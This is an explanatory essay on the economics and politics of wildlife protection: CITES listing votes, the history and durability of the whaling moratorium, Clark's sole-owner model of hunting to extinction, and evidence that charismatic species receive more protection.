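Thirty-six years after the ban took effect, a majority still supports it, but it hasn't ended poaching. Challender and colleagues say poaching and smuggling continue at worrying levels despite two monitoring systems, national action plans and campaigns to discourage buyers. Nobody knows how many elephants there would be without the ban, so its failure to stop poaching doesn't prove that it was useless. The general finding about listing doesn't depend on this case either, because Heid and Márquez-Ramos got similar results when they repeated their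 analysis without elephants, sharks, turtles and whales, whose listings are the most disputed.

### The votes at Samarkand

The parties considered 50 listing proposals at Samarkand and accepted many without a vote. The proposals that were most disputed and had the closest votes show which species a majority of governments will and won't protect.

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
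| Ban commercial trade in oceanic whitetip sharks | 110 | 22 | 6 | Adopted |
| Require permits for gulper sharks | 113 | 19 | 6 | Adopted |
| Set a zero export quota for wild wedgefishes | 118 | 20 | 2 | Adopted |
| Require permits for guggul, a resin-producing tree | 79 | 39 | 15 | Adopted |
| Ban commercial trade in striped hyenas | 75 | 47 | 13 | Rejected |
| Require permits for all freshwater eels of the genus *Anguilla* | 35 | 100 | 8 | Rejected |
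| Require permits for six sea cucumbers (second vote) | 59 | 72 | 8 | Rejected |
| Allow Namibia to sell black rhino horn | 28 | 80 | 9 | Rejected |
| Allow Namibia to sell white rhino horn | 31 | 70 | 18 | Rejected |
| Allow Namibia to sell ivory | 22 | 81 | 14 | Rejected |

The two-thirds rule decided some of these results. Guggul received exactly the votes it needed. A proposal to ban trade in striped hyenas won 75 of 122 votes, a clear majority but less than two-thirds. Some parties thought the evidence was too weak, partly because studies of the hyena's decline had appeared only in Russian. Tajikistan then made a weaker proposal to require permits, and the parties adopted it by consensus.

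Commercial value seems to have worked against some species. Fishers sell eels and sea cucumbers in large quantities, and opponents of the eel proposal spoke of lost livelihoods. But sharks are valuable too, and the shark proposals passed easily, with strong support from Pacific island states, where sharks matter both economically and culturally. The vote therefore depends on who would bear the cost of protection as well as on the species' market price. Most parties have no financial interest in any particular species, so they can vote to protect it at little expense. Namibia has to guard its elephants and its ivory, while many of the governments that refused to let it sell the ivory have no elephants.

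The parties were more willing to relax the rules for Kazakhstan. Its saiga, a steppe antelope, recovered from about 21,000 animals in 2003 to nearly 4 million in 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Mongolia objected because it feared for its own small herds, but the parties agreed to let Kazakhstan resume limited trade under extra safeguards, as CITES is supposed to allow when a species recovers.

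### What a trade treaty leaves out

The treaty defines trade as "export, re-export, import and introduction from the sea", according to the text on the UN treaty portal InforMEA. "Introduction from the sea" means landing animals or plants taken in waters that belong to no state. The treaty's rules apply only to shipments across a border or from these waters, although its guidance also encourages governments to control hunting and sales at home. The white-lipped peccary, a wild relative of the pig, is in Appendix II, but in parts of South America hunters threaten it by supplying local markets, where export permits don't apply.

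Overexploitation of all kinds also threatens about 16,000 species on the Red List, but international trade is known to contribute to the threat for only a minority of them. Challender and colleagues add that many species listed under CITES face more acute threats, such as farming, that the convention was not designed to address.

Heid and Márquez-Ramos controlled for changes in each country over time, such as wars and the spread of farmland, to isolate the effect of listing. The gain they found is therefore what trade rules add while habitat loss continues to reduce many of the same populations. They contrast CITES with the US Endangered Species Act, which can in effect prevent development on land where a listed species lives. CITES gives neither its parties nor its Secretariat that power.

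## What saved the whales?

The whaling moratorium goes further than CITES because it limits killing as well as trade. When it took effect in 1986, whalers had already run short of the most valuable species, and most countries had given up whaling. The ban therefore deserves less credit than people often give it for the strong recovery of several kinds of whale since then. It still saved a great many whales, mostly minkes, the smallest that the big fleets hunted. It passed because most of the governments that voted for it had no whalers to protect.

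### A club of whalers

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, dates modern whaling to the 1860s, when crews combined steam-powered ships with explosive harpoons. This let them catch blue and fin whales, which had been too fast for men in rowing boats. Whalers killed an estimated 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *69th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC69)* (2024), and in the 1960s they were still killing nearly 70,000 a year.

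Whaling countries dominated the commission for its first quarter of a century. In the Antarctic they shared a single quota, counted in "blue whale units". One unit stood for one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, roughly in line with the oil each yielded. For several seasons after the Second World War the limit was 16,000 units. Fleets could fill it with any mix of species, so a gunner who met one of the last blue whales had a strong reason to shoot it, since it yielded about as much oil as two fin whales. At first no country had its own share of the quota, so the fleets raced each other until they reached the total and the season closed.

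The whaling countries coordinated, but they set the total catch far too high. By the 1962/63 season the fleets could not find enough whales to fill the quota. The commission banned hunting humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere in 1963 and blue whales there soon afterwards, when so few remained that a ban cost the industry little. It stopped setting quotas in blue whale units in 1972.

Soviet fleets ignored even these rules. Between the late 1940s and the 1970s they killed about 180,000 whales that they never reported. In the Southern Hemisphere they declared 2,710 humpbacks and killed more than 48,000. Russian scientists revealed the true figures in the 1990s. Until 1972, the only inspectors on Soviet ships were Soviet. Members of the commission then began to exchange observers, and most of the cheating stopped. Soviet managers had production targets to meet, and crews often wasted much of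 the carcass, so ordinary demand doesn't explain the slaughter very well.

### How the majority changed

In June 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. The whaling commission rejected the idea a few weeks later, with 4 votes for, 6 against and 4 abstentions. Ten years later, 25 of the 37 governments that took part in the vote on the moratorium supported it.

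Some of the old members had stopped whaling. Britain sold its last Antarctic fleet in 1963, the Netherlands followed in 1964, and the United States closed its last whaling station in the early 1970s. Many of the new members had never had a whaling industry to defend. Any country can join the commission, and the new members included the Seychelles, Oman and landlocked Switzerland, though the Swiss abstained in the 1982 vote.

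Public feeling turned against whaling over the same years. An album of humpback songs sold widely in the United States after 1970, and in 1975 Greenpeace activists steered inflatable boats between Soviet harpoons and sperm whales. In Australia, protests against the last whaling station led to a public inquiry in 1978. While the inquiry was still under way, the company announced that it would close the station because the market for sperm whale oil had collapsed. The inquiry then recommended that Australia oppose whaling everywhere, and the government agreed, which was much easier to do once the country's own industry was shutting down.

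Governments have also switched sides in both directions since the vote. Brazil opposed the moratorium in 1982 and now campaigns for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic. Antigua and Barbuda voted for the moratorium and now leads the effort to undo it.

### Scarcity, law or sentiment

Schneider and Pearce (2005), in *Did regulation save the whales?*, argued that economics did more for whales than the moratorium. Their statistical analysis of twentieth-century catches showed that whalers moved to other species as the most profitable ones ran low. The total catch peaked in the early 1960s, some twenty years before the moratorium vote, and then fell. Scarce whales cost more to find. Manufacturers replaced whale oil with other products, and people bought less of it as they grew richer. Schneider and Pearce concluded that scarcity and rising incomes mattered most, though environmental feeling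 also contributed, and that regulation followed the fall in catches.

A ban adopted in 1982 cannot have caused a decline in catches that began in the 1960s. But the decline doesn't show that whales were being saved, because catches also fall when almost no whales are left. Scarcity doesn't reliably protect a species, since in some conditions hunters earn most by killing the last animals too. And prices would not have restrained Soviet crews who were whaling to meet a state plan.

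Antarctic minke whales were still plentiful and worth hunting when the whaling moratorium began, so their catches help separate the effect of the law from that of the market. In the 1985/86 season, the first with a limit of zero, Japan took 1,941 minkes and the Soviet Union 3,028, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*. Both had objected to the moratorium, so it did not bind them. Two years later the Soviet fleet had stopped, and Japan took only 273 under a research permit. Catches fell even though minkes had not become scarce and Japanese people still wanted whale meat.

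However, the minkes owed their reprieve to both the moratorium and a powerful country that was willing to punish those who refused it. Under a 1979 US law, any country that undermined the commission could lose its fishing rights in American waters. The fish there were worth far more to Japan than its whales, so it agreed to withdraw its objection. Without the threat, Japan might have kept its objection and gone on whaling, as Norway did.

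A change in values best explains why commercial whaling never came back on a large scale. An essay republished by GeoGarage (2024) attributes the ban to societies that had begun to worry about the environmental damage caused by affluence. The 1982 text required the commission to review whale stocks by 1990 and consider new catch limits, so it did not make the ban permanent. In 1994 the members accepted a cautious method their scientists had developed for calculating such limits, but they have never used it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that talks on inspecting a revived industry had broken down by 2007. Governments that only wanted to avoid overhunting would have had good reason to finish those talks, but many governments wanted no commercial whaling at any level.

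The members' stated reasons for the moratorium have also shifted, and it has outlasted its original justification because people found new ones. In 2024 the members passed a resolution, quoted by Mark Simmonds of the conservation group OceanCare, that defended the moratorium partly as a precaution against "growing threats to cetaceans from direct and indirect human activities". Cetaceans are whales, dolphins and porpoises.

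Norway comes closest to showing what would happen without a ban, since its objection leaves it free to hunt. The government set a quota of 1,406 minkes for 2025, but EIA predicted that whalers would leave most of them alone because hunting them was unprofitable, and they caught 428. The low catch supports Schneider and Pearce, but the ban may itself have reduced demand, because a generation of Europeans and Americans has grown up without whale products, and CITES prevents Norway from selling the meat to most other countries.

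Another useful case would be a government closing a thriving whaling industry purely because its citizens objected. Iceland may come close. AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026) reports that the government plans to submit a bill in February 2027 that could ban whaling for good. But only one Icelandic company still hunts fin whales, and it kept its ships in port in 2025 because the meat would have sold too cheaply in Japan. So even in Iceland, moral objections would prevail over an industry that was already weak.

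Scarcity and cheaper substitutes therefore did the most to reduce whaling before 1980, and they left few governments with anything to lose from a ban. That gave people who cared about whales a chance to win the vote. This fits the second premise of the argument from wildlife treaties, but it makes the case less encouraging than it looks. Governments protected whales when they had come to value them alive and had little to lose by protecting them, and the record offers little evidence of what they would have done if they'd had a lot to lose.

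### Why the ban has lasted

The side that wants more whaling has won a majority once since 1982. At a meeting on St Kitts in 2006, Japan and its allies proposed a declaration that called the moratorium "no longer necessary", and it passed by 33 votes to 32. *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*, by the campaign coalition Whalewatch, blamed Denmark for the decisive vote. The coalition feared a return to the days of the "whalers' club".

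The declaration had no legal effect. Lifting the moratorium requires amending the Schedule, the binding annex that contains it, and an amendment needs three-quarters of the votes. With 65 governments voting, the whaling side would have needed 49 votes, 16 more than it had.

The three-quarters rule also blocks proposals from governments that oppose whaling. At Lima in 2024, members backed the moratorium by 37 votes to 12, but a proposal for a South Atlantic whale sanctuary failed by 40 votes to 14, or 74.1% in favor, according to EIA's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. Of the 14 governments that voted against the sanctuary, only Norway hunts whales commercially. Most of the others were small Caribbean, Pacific and West African states, and critics have long accused Japan of winning such votes with aid.

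The moratorium could easily have failed in the same way. If two governments had switched from yes to no in 1982, the commission might not have adopted it in the next forty years. Most members sincerely support the ban, but it survives partly because the majority in 1982 was just large enough to pass it.

### The ways out

Members can opt out of a change to the Schedule by objecting within 90 days. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium in time, and Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland did not object in time. It left the commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium that other members dispute, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

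Japan relied on a different exception after it withdrew its objection. Article VIII of the whaling convention lets any government license its citizens to kill whales for research, and the government decides how many. The article also calls for people to use the carcasses, so the meat could be sold legally. By the late 2000s, Japan's Antarctic programme allowed for about 850 minkes, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year, though it never took the humpbacks.

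Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010. The court ruled in 2014 that the programme's scientific aims did not justify the number of whales killed, and ordered Japan to end the programme. Japan obeyed, then announced a new, smaller Antarctic programme in 2015. The ruling had found fault with one programme but left Article VIII in place. In 2018 the commission rejected a Japanese proposal to allow commercial whaling again, and Japan left the following year.

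Japan's departure from the commission made whales in the Antarctic safer but put those around Japan in more danger. As a non-member, Japan could no longer use research permits, and its government ended the Antarctic hunt and confined whaling to Japanese waters. The Fisheries Agency of Japan says it calculates catch limits with the method the commission accepted in 1994 but never used. The agency added fin whales to the hunt in July 2024.

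The latest catches are small by historical standards. The figures for Japan and Norway come from the campaign group Marine Connection, and those for Iceland from AsiaOne.

| Country | Recent catch | Quota | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 428 minke whales in 2025 | 1,406 | Objection to the moratorium |
| Japan | 143 Bryde's, 60 fin, 55 minke and 35 sei whales in 2025 | Filled for fin and Bryde's whales only | No longer a member |
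| Iceland | 80 fin whales in 2026, up to 9 September | 150 | Disputed reservation |

Norway raised its whaling quota again for 2026, to 1,641 minke whales, according to Inside Climate News' *Norway Reopens Annual Whale Hunt Despite Pressure to End Commercial Whaling*. Demand for whale meat in Japan has fallen sharply, as Species Unite's *Commercial whaling continues in three countries, 40 years after ban* notes.

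The three countries caught more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024, according to EIA's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024). Whalers in the 1960s killed more than that in a single year, though catches had already fallen considerably before the ban. The opt-outs have let some whaling continue, but they haven't brought back the old industry. They may also have made the moratorium easier to adopt, since governments that disliked it could opt out and stay in the commission.

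### The meeting in Hobart

The commission met again in Hobart, Tasmania, at the end of September 2026, eighty years after the convention was signed. Antigua and Barbuda's resolution would have started the commission on a programme for managing whales as a resource, though it could not have lifted the moratorium by itself. Alberts reports that Grenada, which had not sponsored the resolution, formally withdrew it. OceanCare's *IWC70* attributes the withdrawal to massive opposition from other members. Antigua and Barbuda then tried and failed to block an increase in the commission's budget.

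The South Atlantic sanctuary failed as well. It had missed by one vote in 2024, according to Kämmerer's *Blog zur IWC-Tagung 2026* (2026), and this time it fell four votes short. taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026) points out that Finland and Luxembourg, which support the sanctuary, did not come to Tasmania. A proposal with a safe majority of supporters can fail because some of those governments don't care enough about it to attend.

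Dolphins and other small cetaceans fared worse than the great whales. The moratorium doesn't cover them, and Switzerland proposed a resolution against hunting them, particularly where the hunts are connected with commercial fishing, but withdrew it on the third day. Delegates approved resolutions on strandings, ship strikes and the trade in fish maw, which is dried swim bladder, a delicacy in China. The nets that fishermen set for the fish that yields one of the most valuable kinds also drown the vaquita, a tiny Mexican porpoise of which only about ten remain.

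The ship-strike resolution passed by vote. It endorses guidelines for identifying where collisions are likely and encourages governments to share data, according to El Chubut's *La Comisión Ballenera Internacional fracasó en su nuevo intento* (2026). It does not require ships to slow down or change course.

### The whales that recovered and the whales that did not

Humpbacks are the main success. By the early 1960s, whalers had reduced the population that migrates along Australia's east coast to a few hundred. In September 2026, about 50,000 humpbacks were passing Australia on their way to Antarctic feeding grounds, according to The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026). Rules that came before the moratorium deserve most of the credit. The commission had protected these humpbacks since 1963, and observers on the ships had made the rule effective by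 the 1970s. The moratorium kept whalers from returning once there were enough humpbacks to be worth hunting.

Blue whales remain rare, even though the commission protected them at almost the same time and its records show no catches of them since the moratorium. They are rare because whalers stopped so late. The Antarctic once had about 239,000 blue whales, and by the early 1970s perhaps 360 were left. The standard survey estimate, now old, is about 2,300 for 1998. That is roughly 1% of the original number, but it is consistent with successful protection, because a population of 360 that grows by 8% a year reaches about 2,500 after 25 years. If they have kept growing at anything like that rate, there are several times as many today, but nobody has a reliable recent count.

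Ending hunting has not been enough to save the North Atlantic right whale. Governments have banned the hunting of right whales since 1935, longer than for any other large whale. There were about 480 North Atlantic right whales around 2010 and about 384 in 2024, up slightly from an even lower point. They live off the crowded east coast of North America, where they get caught in the ropes of lobster and crab traps and collide with ships. More than four-fifths have scars from fishing gear. A rope can cut into a whale for months before the whale dies, and dragging gear around leaves females too weak to breed.

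Warming water has made the danger worse. After 2010, the tiny crustaceans that right whales eat became scarcer in the whales' usual feeding grounds, and many whales followed their food north into the Gulf of St Lawrence. Canada had few rules to protect them there, and in 2017 at least 17 right whales died in Canadian and American waters, a heavy loss for such a small population. Canada has since begun closing fishing grounds and slowing ships when whales are nearby.

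Fishing gear kills an estimated 300,000 cetaceans a year worldwide, while commercial whalers now kill fewer than a thousand. Most of the 300,000 are dolphins and porpoises, so the figure overstates the danger to large whales. The commission's catch table omits these accidental deaths because they are not whaling.

Protecting right whales from ropes and ships is also harder politically than banning the hunt was. Nobody wants to kill the whales, and many Americans and Canadians would pay something to save them. But the cost falls on lobster fishermen, who would have to buy new gear or stay ashore for part of the season, and on shipowners, who would have to slow down. Since 2008 the United States has made vessels of 65 feet (about 20 metres) or longer travel at ten knots or less in certain places and seasons. In 2022 officials proposed extending the rule to many smaller boats, which also kill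 right whales. Boat owners and ports objected, and the government dropped the plan in January 2025.

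## Would perfectly coordinated hunters spare their prey?

The Antarctic whaling fleets raced each other for a shared catch. A single owner of every whale and every ship would have had no rivals to beat, and could have kept a large stock to hunt for ever. Economists use such a *sole owner*, who controls a whole stock, to model perfect coordination among hunters. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that even a sole owner may hunt a slow-breeding species to extinction, because the money from killing the animals now can earn more if invested elsewhere.

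### Why uncoordinated hunters take too much

Imagine a sea that can hold 150,000 whales. When it is full, catching a whale costs a tenth of what the whale sells for. The cost doubles every time the number of whales halves, because crews have to search longer. (These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real species.)

A captain who spares a whale loses the whole sale, while most of the benefit goes to other captains, who will probably catch the whale or its calves. So captains keep hunting, and new ships keep joining them, as long as a whale sells for more than it costs to catch. The stock settles at 15,000 whales, where the cost of catching a whale equals its price. By then, competition has eliminated nearly all the profit the hunters could have made.

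The economist H. Scott Gordon described this outcome for fisheries in 1954, and economists now treat it as the standard example of mismanagement, according to Munro and Sumaila's *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics* (2015). In 1955, Anthony Scott pointed out that a sole owner who cared only about the current season would produce the same result. Competition therefore makes patient hunters behave as if they had no interest in the future. Smith's *The Primitive Hunter Culture, Pleistocene Extinction, and the Rise of Agriculture* (1975) used similar reasoning to explain why mammoths and mastodons, which were easy to hunt, valuable to kill and slow to breed, disappeared.

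Unrestricted hunting doesn't always do harm. *Harvesting the Commons* (Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger, 2016) models a stock that anyone may use, at a fixed cost per unit taken. If whale numbers can grow by up to 5% a year, the imaginary sea can replace at most 1,875 whales annually. Suppose each hunter wants one whale a year and finds a second not worth taking. A thousand such hunters can start with a full sea and hunt for ever without an agreement. Three thousand will take more than the sea can replace, and the whales will run out even though all the hunters would have gained from a limit.

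Dasgupta and colleagues looked only at species whose numbers can grow faster than the rate at which people discount the future. For species whose numbers grow more slowly, they note, even hunters who cooperated perfectly would do best to use up the stock, which is Clark's result.

### Why a sole owner might kill the last whale

Before Clark, many economists assumed that ownership would prevent this. Crutchfield and Zellner's 1962 study of the Pacific halibut fishery concluded that a private owner, however impatient, would never reduce a stock below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch.

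To see where that goes wrong, leave out the cost of hunting for the moment. Suppose the stock grows each year by

F(x) = rx(1 − x/K)

where x is the number of whales, K is the number the sea can hold, and r is the growth rate when whales are few and have plenty of food. Biologists call this logistic growth. If the owner leaves one more whale in the sea, yearly growth changes by

F′(x) = r(1 − 2x/K)

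An extra whale's net contribution to the population's growth is close to r when whales are scarce, and falls as they become crowded. Above half of K it is negative, because the extra whale then reduces the others' growth by more than it adds.

The owner sells whales at a price p and has a *discount rate* d, the yearly rate at which a decision-maker counts future gains for less than present ones. For a business, d is roughly what its money could earn in other investments. Killing a whale brings in p, which then earns pd a year. Sparing it adds F′(x) whales a year, worth pF′(x). The owner therefore hunts as long as F′(x) is below d, and stops where the two are equal:

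F′(x) = d, which gives x = (K/2)(1 − d/r)

The price cancels out, so a higher price doesn't change the number of whales the owner keeps. With K = 150,000, r = 5% and d = 3%, the owner keeps 30,000 whales. An owner who doesn't discount the future keeps 75,000, half the natural number. Once d reaches r, the owner keeps none.

If d = 8%, the $10,000 from selling a whale could earn $800 a year in other investments. Sparing the whale adds at most one-twentieth of a whale a year, worth $500. The same is true of every whale, including the last, so the owner kills them all, despite having no competitors and making no mistake.

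### Giving living whales a value

So far the owner has valued whales only for what they sell for. Suppose each living whale is also worth v a year to the owner, perhaps because tourists pay to see it or because the owner likes having whales around. Sparing a whale now brings pF′(x) + v a year, and the condition becomes

F′(x) = d − v/p

The stock therefore depends on v as a share of the price of a dead whale. With K = 150,000, r = 5% and d = 8%, the illustrative results are:

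| Yearly value of a living whale, as a share of its price | The same value if a dead whale sells for $10,000 | Whales the owner keeps | Yearly catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% or less | $300 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | $500 | 30,000 | 1,200 |
| 8% | $800 | 75,000 | 1,875 |
| 13% or more | $1,300 or more | 150,000 | 0 |

An owner who cares enough about whales to value each living one at $200 a year still kills them all. When that yearly value is between 3% and 13% of the price of a dead whale, each extra percentage point saves 15,000 whales. Cutting the discount rate by a point has the same effect, so patience can partly make up for caring less about whales. But if hunting costs nothing, patience alone cannot save more than half of them.

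Fisher (1987), in *Aspects of Species Extinction*, made a similar change to the model and found extinction less likely, though still possible. He valued the living stock for the genetic information it contains. He argued that larger populations are worth more because they contain more variety, which plant breeders can use, for example, to protect wheat from disease.

The table uses the same v for every whale, but each additional whale probably adds less existence value. Someone who wants whales to survive may care a great deal about the first 5,000 and very little about the next 100,000. With d at 8%, an owner with those preferences would kill about 97% of the whales and keep about 5,000, so the species would survive.

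### When the last whales cost too much to catch

The obvious objection is that hunting isn't free, and an owner who wants to make money will stop looking for the last few whales. If c(x) is the cost of catching one whale when there are x of them, the owner's condition, without v, becomes

F′(x) − c′(x)F(x)/(p − c(x)) = d

Each whale left in the sea makes the others cheaper to catch, so c′(x) is negative and the extra term is positive. With the costs from the first example and a discount rate of 8%, the sole owner keeps about 27,600 whales instead of none. Uncoordinated hunters would leave 15,000, and an owner who didn't discount the future would keep 82,500. So in this example coordination nearly doubles the stock, but more than four-fifths of the whales still disappear.

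Clark and his co-author Gordon Munro stressed that extinction can be the best policy only if the price stays above the cost of catching an animal even as the stock falls towards zero. Clark's original condition was also stricter than the formula that ignores costs. Struben's *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources* quotes Clark's 1973 article, which states that extinction will follow when the discount rate is more than twice the maximum rate of reproduction. In the whale example, that means a discount rate above 10%. Between 5% and 10%, the result depends on how quickly costs rise.

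*The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* (Sinn, 1982) showed that if each fisherman's catch shrinks towards nothing as the fish disappear, some fish will always be left that nobody can profitably catch, however slowly the species breeds. Sinn allowed two exceptions. Animals that gather in herds or shoals, such as the Peruvian anchovy, may stay easy to catch until very few remain. A species may also need a minimum number of animals to survive. If it needs 500 and hunting stays profitable down to 200, it will die out even though hunters would stop at 200.

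*Economics and the Resumption of Commercial Whaling* gives a more realistic example of the effect of costs. It models minke whales in the Northeast Atlantic and finds plausible combinations of prices, costs and catching power at which the best policy is not to hunt at all, because the profits are too poor. The population then settles at about 82,000 adults.

Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton challenged Clark most directly in *The Economics of Overexploitation Revisited* (2007). According to Munro and Sumaila, the article presented evidence that in practice the most profitable stock is larger than the one that gives the largest sustainable catch, and that even high discount rates pose no threat of extinction. Clark, Munro and Sumaila replied in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources* (2010) that fears of extinction under private ownership were "not baseless". Commenting on that reply,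 Kompas and colleagues conceded less than Clark wanted, arguing that nobody can presume an owner would exterminate a stock, even one that grows slowly.

The mathematical part of the dispute concerns how the catch responds to hunting effort E and to the number of animals:

catch = q × E^α × x^β

Here q is a constant. In the usual model α and β are both 1, so doubling either the effort or the number of animals doubles the catch. For animals in dense shoals, β can be close to zero, because the boats fill their nets whether the sea holds many shoals or few. Clark showed that if α and β add up to more than 1, extinction is never the best policy. If they add up to 1 or less, extinction is the best policy under some combination of prices, costs and discount rates. Munro and Sumaila report that the critics' own estimates for one of the fisheries in the 2007 article added up to exactly 1. The critics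 are probably right that costs protect many species from a profit-seeking owner, but they haven't shown that costs protect all of them.

### How many animals are left when coordination begins

Clark's basic model also assumes that the owner can sell any number of whales at the same price. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper and colleagues (1979) dropped this assumption and found that if the discount rate is higher than the species' growth rate, extinction is the best policy only when the starting stock is already small.

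Suppose buyers want 1,000 whales a year and will pay nothing for more. An owner who starts with a full stock can sell 1,000 every year forever and has no reason to kill more, whatever the discount rate. Below about 23,800 whales, however, the stock can no longer replace a yearly catch of 1,000. The owner must then either let it recover or use it up, and an impatient owner will use it up if it is small enough. The same owner might therefore conserve a plentiful species and finish off a depleted one. Cropper's later paper, *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, found that if a species needs a minimum number to survive, extinction can be the most profitable choice for a small stock at any discount rate.

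Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979), in *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, also considered an owner who cannot resell a fleet. Once the owner has paid for the ships, only running costs such as fuel and wages matter, so it is profitable to hunt the stock down further than if the owner still had to buy them. But an owner who takes over a depleted stock and wants a larger one should stop hunting altogether until the stock has recovered or nearly recovered. Competing owners would find that very hard to arrange, so coordination can help a great deal here.

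### What coordination adds

Caring about whales does little good when anyone can hunt them. Even if every captain would pay $1,000 a year to keep a whale alive, a captain who spared one would mostly be leaving it for someone else to shoot. A sole owner can act on that preference. In the model, coordination lets hunters act on their patience and their affection for whales, but it doesn't give them either. If they place no value on a living whale (v is zero) and their discount rate is high, coordinating only lets them keep the profits that competition would have wasted.

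It also matters who is coordinating. If all the whaling companies merged, their v would include only benefits they could charge for. A person who is glad that whales exist pays the company nothing. Munro and Sumaila therefore expect private owners to give existence value very little weight, but they expect a manager acting for the whole of society to count it and to have a lower discount rate.

The model assumes that the owner knows exactly how many whales there are and how fast they breed, can always find another investment that pays d, and has no moral objection to killing any number of whales. Real owners make mistakes. Struben cites experiments by Moxnes in which people managing fish or reindeer kept overexploiting them, even though there was no shared commons. Such mistakes would make sole ownership more dangerous than it is in the model. A moral rule against extermination would make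 it safer and, unlike v, could not be overridden by a high enough price for whale meat.

### Land that pays better without animals

Few people want to farm the open ocean, so Clark could treat the whales' living space as free. A landowner, however, has to choose between wildlife and other uses of the land. *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised* (Swanson, 1994) therefore treats wild species as assets that compete for investment. An owner may get rid of a poor asset by hunting it, leaving it unguarded, or converting its habitat to a more profitable use.

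In his doctoral thesis, *The International Regulation of Extinction*, Swanson added land to Clark's model. An extra hectare lets a species produce more young each year. The owner keeps that hectare wild only if

(value of one more animal × extra animals per year) / price of the hectare ≥ d

If it earns less than that, the owner sells the land or ploughs it up. Swanson calls this "undercutting". It can destroy species that nobody hunts, including unnamed insects and plants, because they have no value to set against the profits from cattle or crops.

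People may value animals enough to stop hunting them but not enough to leave them their land. Swanson estimates that an elephant needs about 50 hectares of good grazing. Suppose cattle would earn $40 a year per hectare. Keeping one elephant then costs $2,000 a year in lost income. An owner who valued each living elephant at $1,500 a year might never shoot one for its ivory, but would still turn its range into pasture.

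Swanson also argues that hunting can go uncontrolled because governments place little value on wildlife. Governments that see elephants as a poor investment don't pay for rangers, so poachers move in. Tanzania, Zambia, Zaire and Sudan together lost about 750,000 elephants during the 1980s, and in the years he surveyed they spent $2 to $18 per square kilometre on their parks. Zimbabwe spent roughly $200 to $280, and its herd grew from 30,000 to 52,000. But in Swanson's own figures, Botswana spent only $10 per square kilometre while its elephants more than tripled. A poor government may also neglect its parks because it lacks money, not because it places little value on wildlife.

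If Swanson is right, a higher price for ivory harms unguarded elephants but helps those living where an owner can keep poachers out and collect the profits. He therefore expected that the ivory ban would protect elephants from hunters, but that farmers would then take their land.

Hunting and habitat loss can also make each other worse. Taylor and Weder (2023), in *On the Economics of Extinction and Mass Extinctions*, point out that shrinking habitat lowers a population's growth rate, so it recovers more slowly from hunting and may die out even if no one hunts it. The North American buffalo first declined because of habitat loss. Then a new tanning method created a market for raw hides, and hunters killed most of the rest.

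An owner who is unsure what a forest is worth has a reason to wait, because clearing it is permanent. In an illustrative version of Fisher's model, cleared land will be worth $60 next year, while the wild forest will be worth either $100 or nothing, with equal probability. The forest's average value is $50, so clearing it now looks better. But an owner who waits can keep the forest if it turns out to be worth $100 and clear it if not, for an average of $80. Waiting is better if the owner loses less than $20 by leaving the land unfarmed this year.

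Swanson thinks individual countries clear too much land, because much of the benefit of a varied natural world goes to people elsewhere. Suppose a hectare of forest is worth $10 a year to the country that owns it and $50 to everyone else, while farming would earn the country $40. The country would clear the forest if it acted alone, but would keep it if other countries paid it more than $30 a year to do so. A sole owner acting for the whole world would also keep it, because its total value is $60. If the forest were worth only $20 to everyone else, its total value would be $30, and a perfectly coordinated world would clear it too.

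## Which species and places do people choose to protect?

The owner in the hunting model placed a known yearly value on each living whale, so the number of surviving whales was easy to calculate. Nobody publishes such a figure for real governments. Inferring one from what they protect would be circular, because it would assume the second premise of the argument from wildlife treaties, that species get protection only as far as people value them, and so could not test it.

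A fair test of the premise needs signs of value that exist before anyone decides on protection. One is an animal's size, which legal protection doesn't change. Another is what people could earn from the land it lives on. If the premise is right, then among species in similar danger, those that people find more appealing will get more money and stronger protection. Governments will also set aside the places that people mind least about giving up, even if other places hold more endangered species. The premise would be doubtful if officials based protection on the risk of extinction and ignored appeal, or if people kept spending heavily on creatures that hardly anyone cares about.

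### Large animals and famous ones

Metrick and Weitzman (1996), in *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation*, tested the first prediction on the US government's decisions about which species to protect and how much to spend on each. They compared "scientific" traits, such as how endangered a species was and how few close relatives it had, with "visceral" traits, such as its physical size and whether people consider it a higher form of life. The visceral traits mattered much more. An earlier version of the study, *Patterns of behavior in biodiversity preservation* (1994), named the bald eagle, the Florida scrub jay and the grizzly bear as charismatic animals that received a lot of attention although they were in relatively little danger.

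US law requires officials to use only scientific evidence when deciding whether a species is endangered. But according to Choices, a magazine on agricultural economics, public opinion and a species' looks still influence the outcome indirectly.

Size is an imperfect measure of appeal, because large animals need more land and may cost more to protect. A study by Bellon instead used fame, measured by how prominent a species is on the internet. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* reports the study's finding that fame had more effect on what US agencies spent on a threatened species than the government's own priority ranking. Fame is also an imperfect measure, because a well-funded campaign can make an animal famous. But campaigns don't change an animal's size, and high protection costs don't explain why people search for it online, so the two studies together are more convincing than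 either alone.

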